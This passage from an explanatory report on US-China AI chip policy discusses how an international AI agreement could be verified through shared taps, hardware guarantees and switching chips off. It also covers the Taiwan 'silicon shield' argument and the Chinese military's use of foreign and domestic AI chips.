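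The taps themselves could contain spying equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both countries use the same design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it and perhaps develop it together. Each could then make its own copies and let the other take some apart. A simple tap made with an old chipmaking process would be much easier to check under a microscope than an AI accelerator, so the two countries could agree on a tap without trusting each other's advanced chips.

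*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a more ambitious approach that could also keep more of each side's work private. An extra processor in a sealed enclosure would monitor each AI chip and enforce rules that several governments had agreed on. Both Nvidia and Huawei would have to build it into their hardware, and nobody has a working version. Ansari thinks designers should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, since no chip can resist every attack by a government that owns it.

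As a last resort, the chips can be turned off. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require this for any AI hardware that inspectors couldn't verify, along with continuing checks that it stayed off. This works equally well for an Ascend and an H100, but the United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the two countries would check each other, so the hardest case remains largely unstudied.

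A split would remove the cheapest way to control the world's chips, which is for the US government to do it through American companies. China was never likely to accept that arrangement in a treaty. Inspections and jointly built devices are slower and more expensive, but they apply equally to both countries.

### Taiwan and the cost of a war

A common argument against separating the two industries is that China's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories makes it less likely to attack the island. Taiwan's supporters call this the "silicon shield". An invasion or blockade would stop TSMC's production, since its factories need foreign parts, chemicals and engineers. Chinese companies would then lose their supplies along with everyone else. If China made all its own chips, it would lose less from an attack.

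Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by 16.7 percent in the first year and America's by 6.7 percent. These figures include losses from sanctions and disrupted trade as well as from chips, so China would avoid only part of the damage even if it made all the chips it needed.

American policy has already reduced what China gets from TSMC. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and about a tenth in recent years. The company can't make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and the November 2026 rule threatens their new phone chips as well. If the shield depends on what China would lose, the controls have weakened it regardless of SMIC's progress.

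Other countries' dependence on TSMC could make an attack on Taiwan more tempting to China. If TSMC's factories stopped, Nvidia would lose most of its supply, and China could briefly become the largest producer of new AI chips despite its small output. TSMC makes some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona, but Koopmanschap and Barten say there is no alternative of comparable scale to TSMC's advanced packaging.

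China couldn't count on that advantage for long, because SMIC still needs Dutch scanners and Japanese photoresist. It can't stockpile photoresist for long, so if Japan joined wartime sanctions, SMIC's advanced lines could run short of it within months. China's dependence on Japan and the Netherlands may therefore restrain it more than its dependence on Taiwan does, at least until Chinese suppliers can replace those materials and machines.

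Capturing TSMC's factories wouldn't solve China's chip problem. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines if China invaded. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself. Many people in Taiwan disliked the idea because carrying it out would wreck their economy, and China might invade for reasons other than chips.

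The most serious objection to the argument that dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking is that China's claim to the island is much older than TSMC, and its leaders may accept enormous losses to enforce it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it sold most of its gas exports to Europe. China hasn't attacked Taiwan, but it has held increasingly large military exercises around the island while still buying its chips. American military power, the difficulty of a sea invasion and the risk of nuclear war could all explain China's restraint, and nobody can isolate the effect of chips. A split in AI hardware would probably weaken deterrence only a little, because the other causes are much stronger.

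### Chips for the Chinese military

For years China's armed forces, a main target of the American controls, relied on foreign chip designs. CSET studied their public purchasing records from 2020 and identified 97 different AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. It found no orders for advanced AI chips designed by Huawei or other Chinese companies. Taiwan's TSMC also helped the military indirectly by making processors for the Chinese designer Phytium, whose chips went into a supercomputer that Chinese engineers reportedly used for research on hypersonic weapons.

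Newer records suggest that this is changing. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military researchers still used and sought Nvidia chips. But Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had studied several hundred military tenders and told Reuters that more contractors were promising to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Such promises don't prove what the contractors installed, and the most sensitive purchases aren't public.

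Huang has argued that China's military won't depend on American chips because Washington could cut them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that American chips have turned up in Chinese military systems. Both can be right, because a military planner has good reason to avoid a foreign chip in a missile that must work during a war, but much less reason to avoid one in a laboratory.

Low yields do not stop China from supplying its armed forces. Under the assumptions used above, 100 wafers would provide about 1,700 to 3,800 Ascend 950s, and a military buyer can pay far more per chip than a cloud company. Many weapons also use older types of chips, which China makes in large quantities. The controls can therefore do little to keep small numbers of good chips from China's military. They are more likely to limit military projects that need very large models, because these require tens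 of thousands of accelerators, which Chinese AI companies are already competing for.
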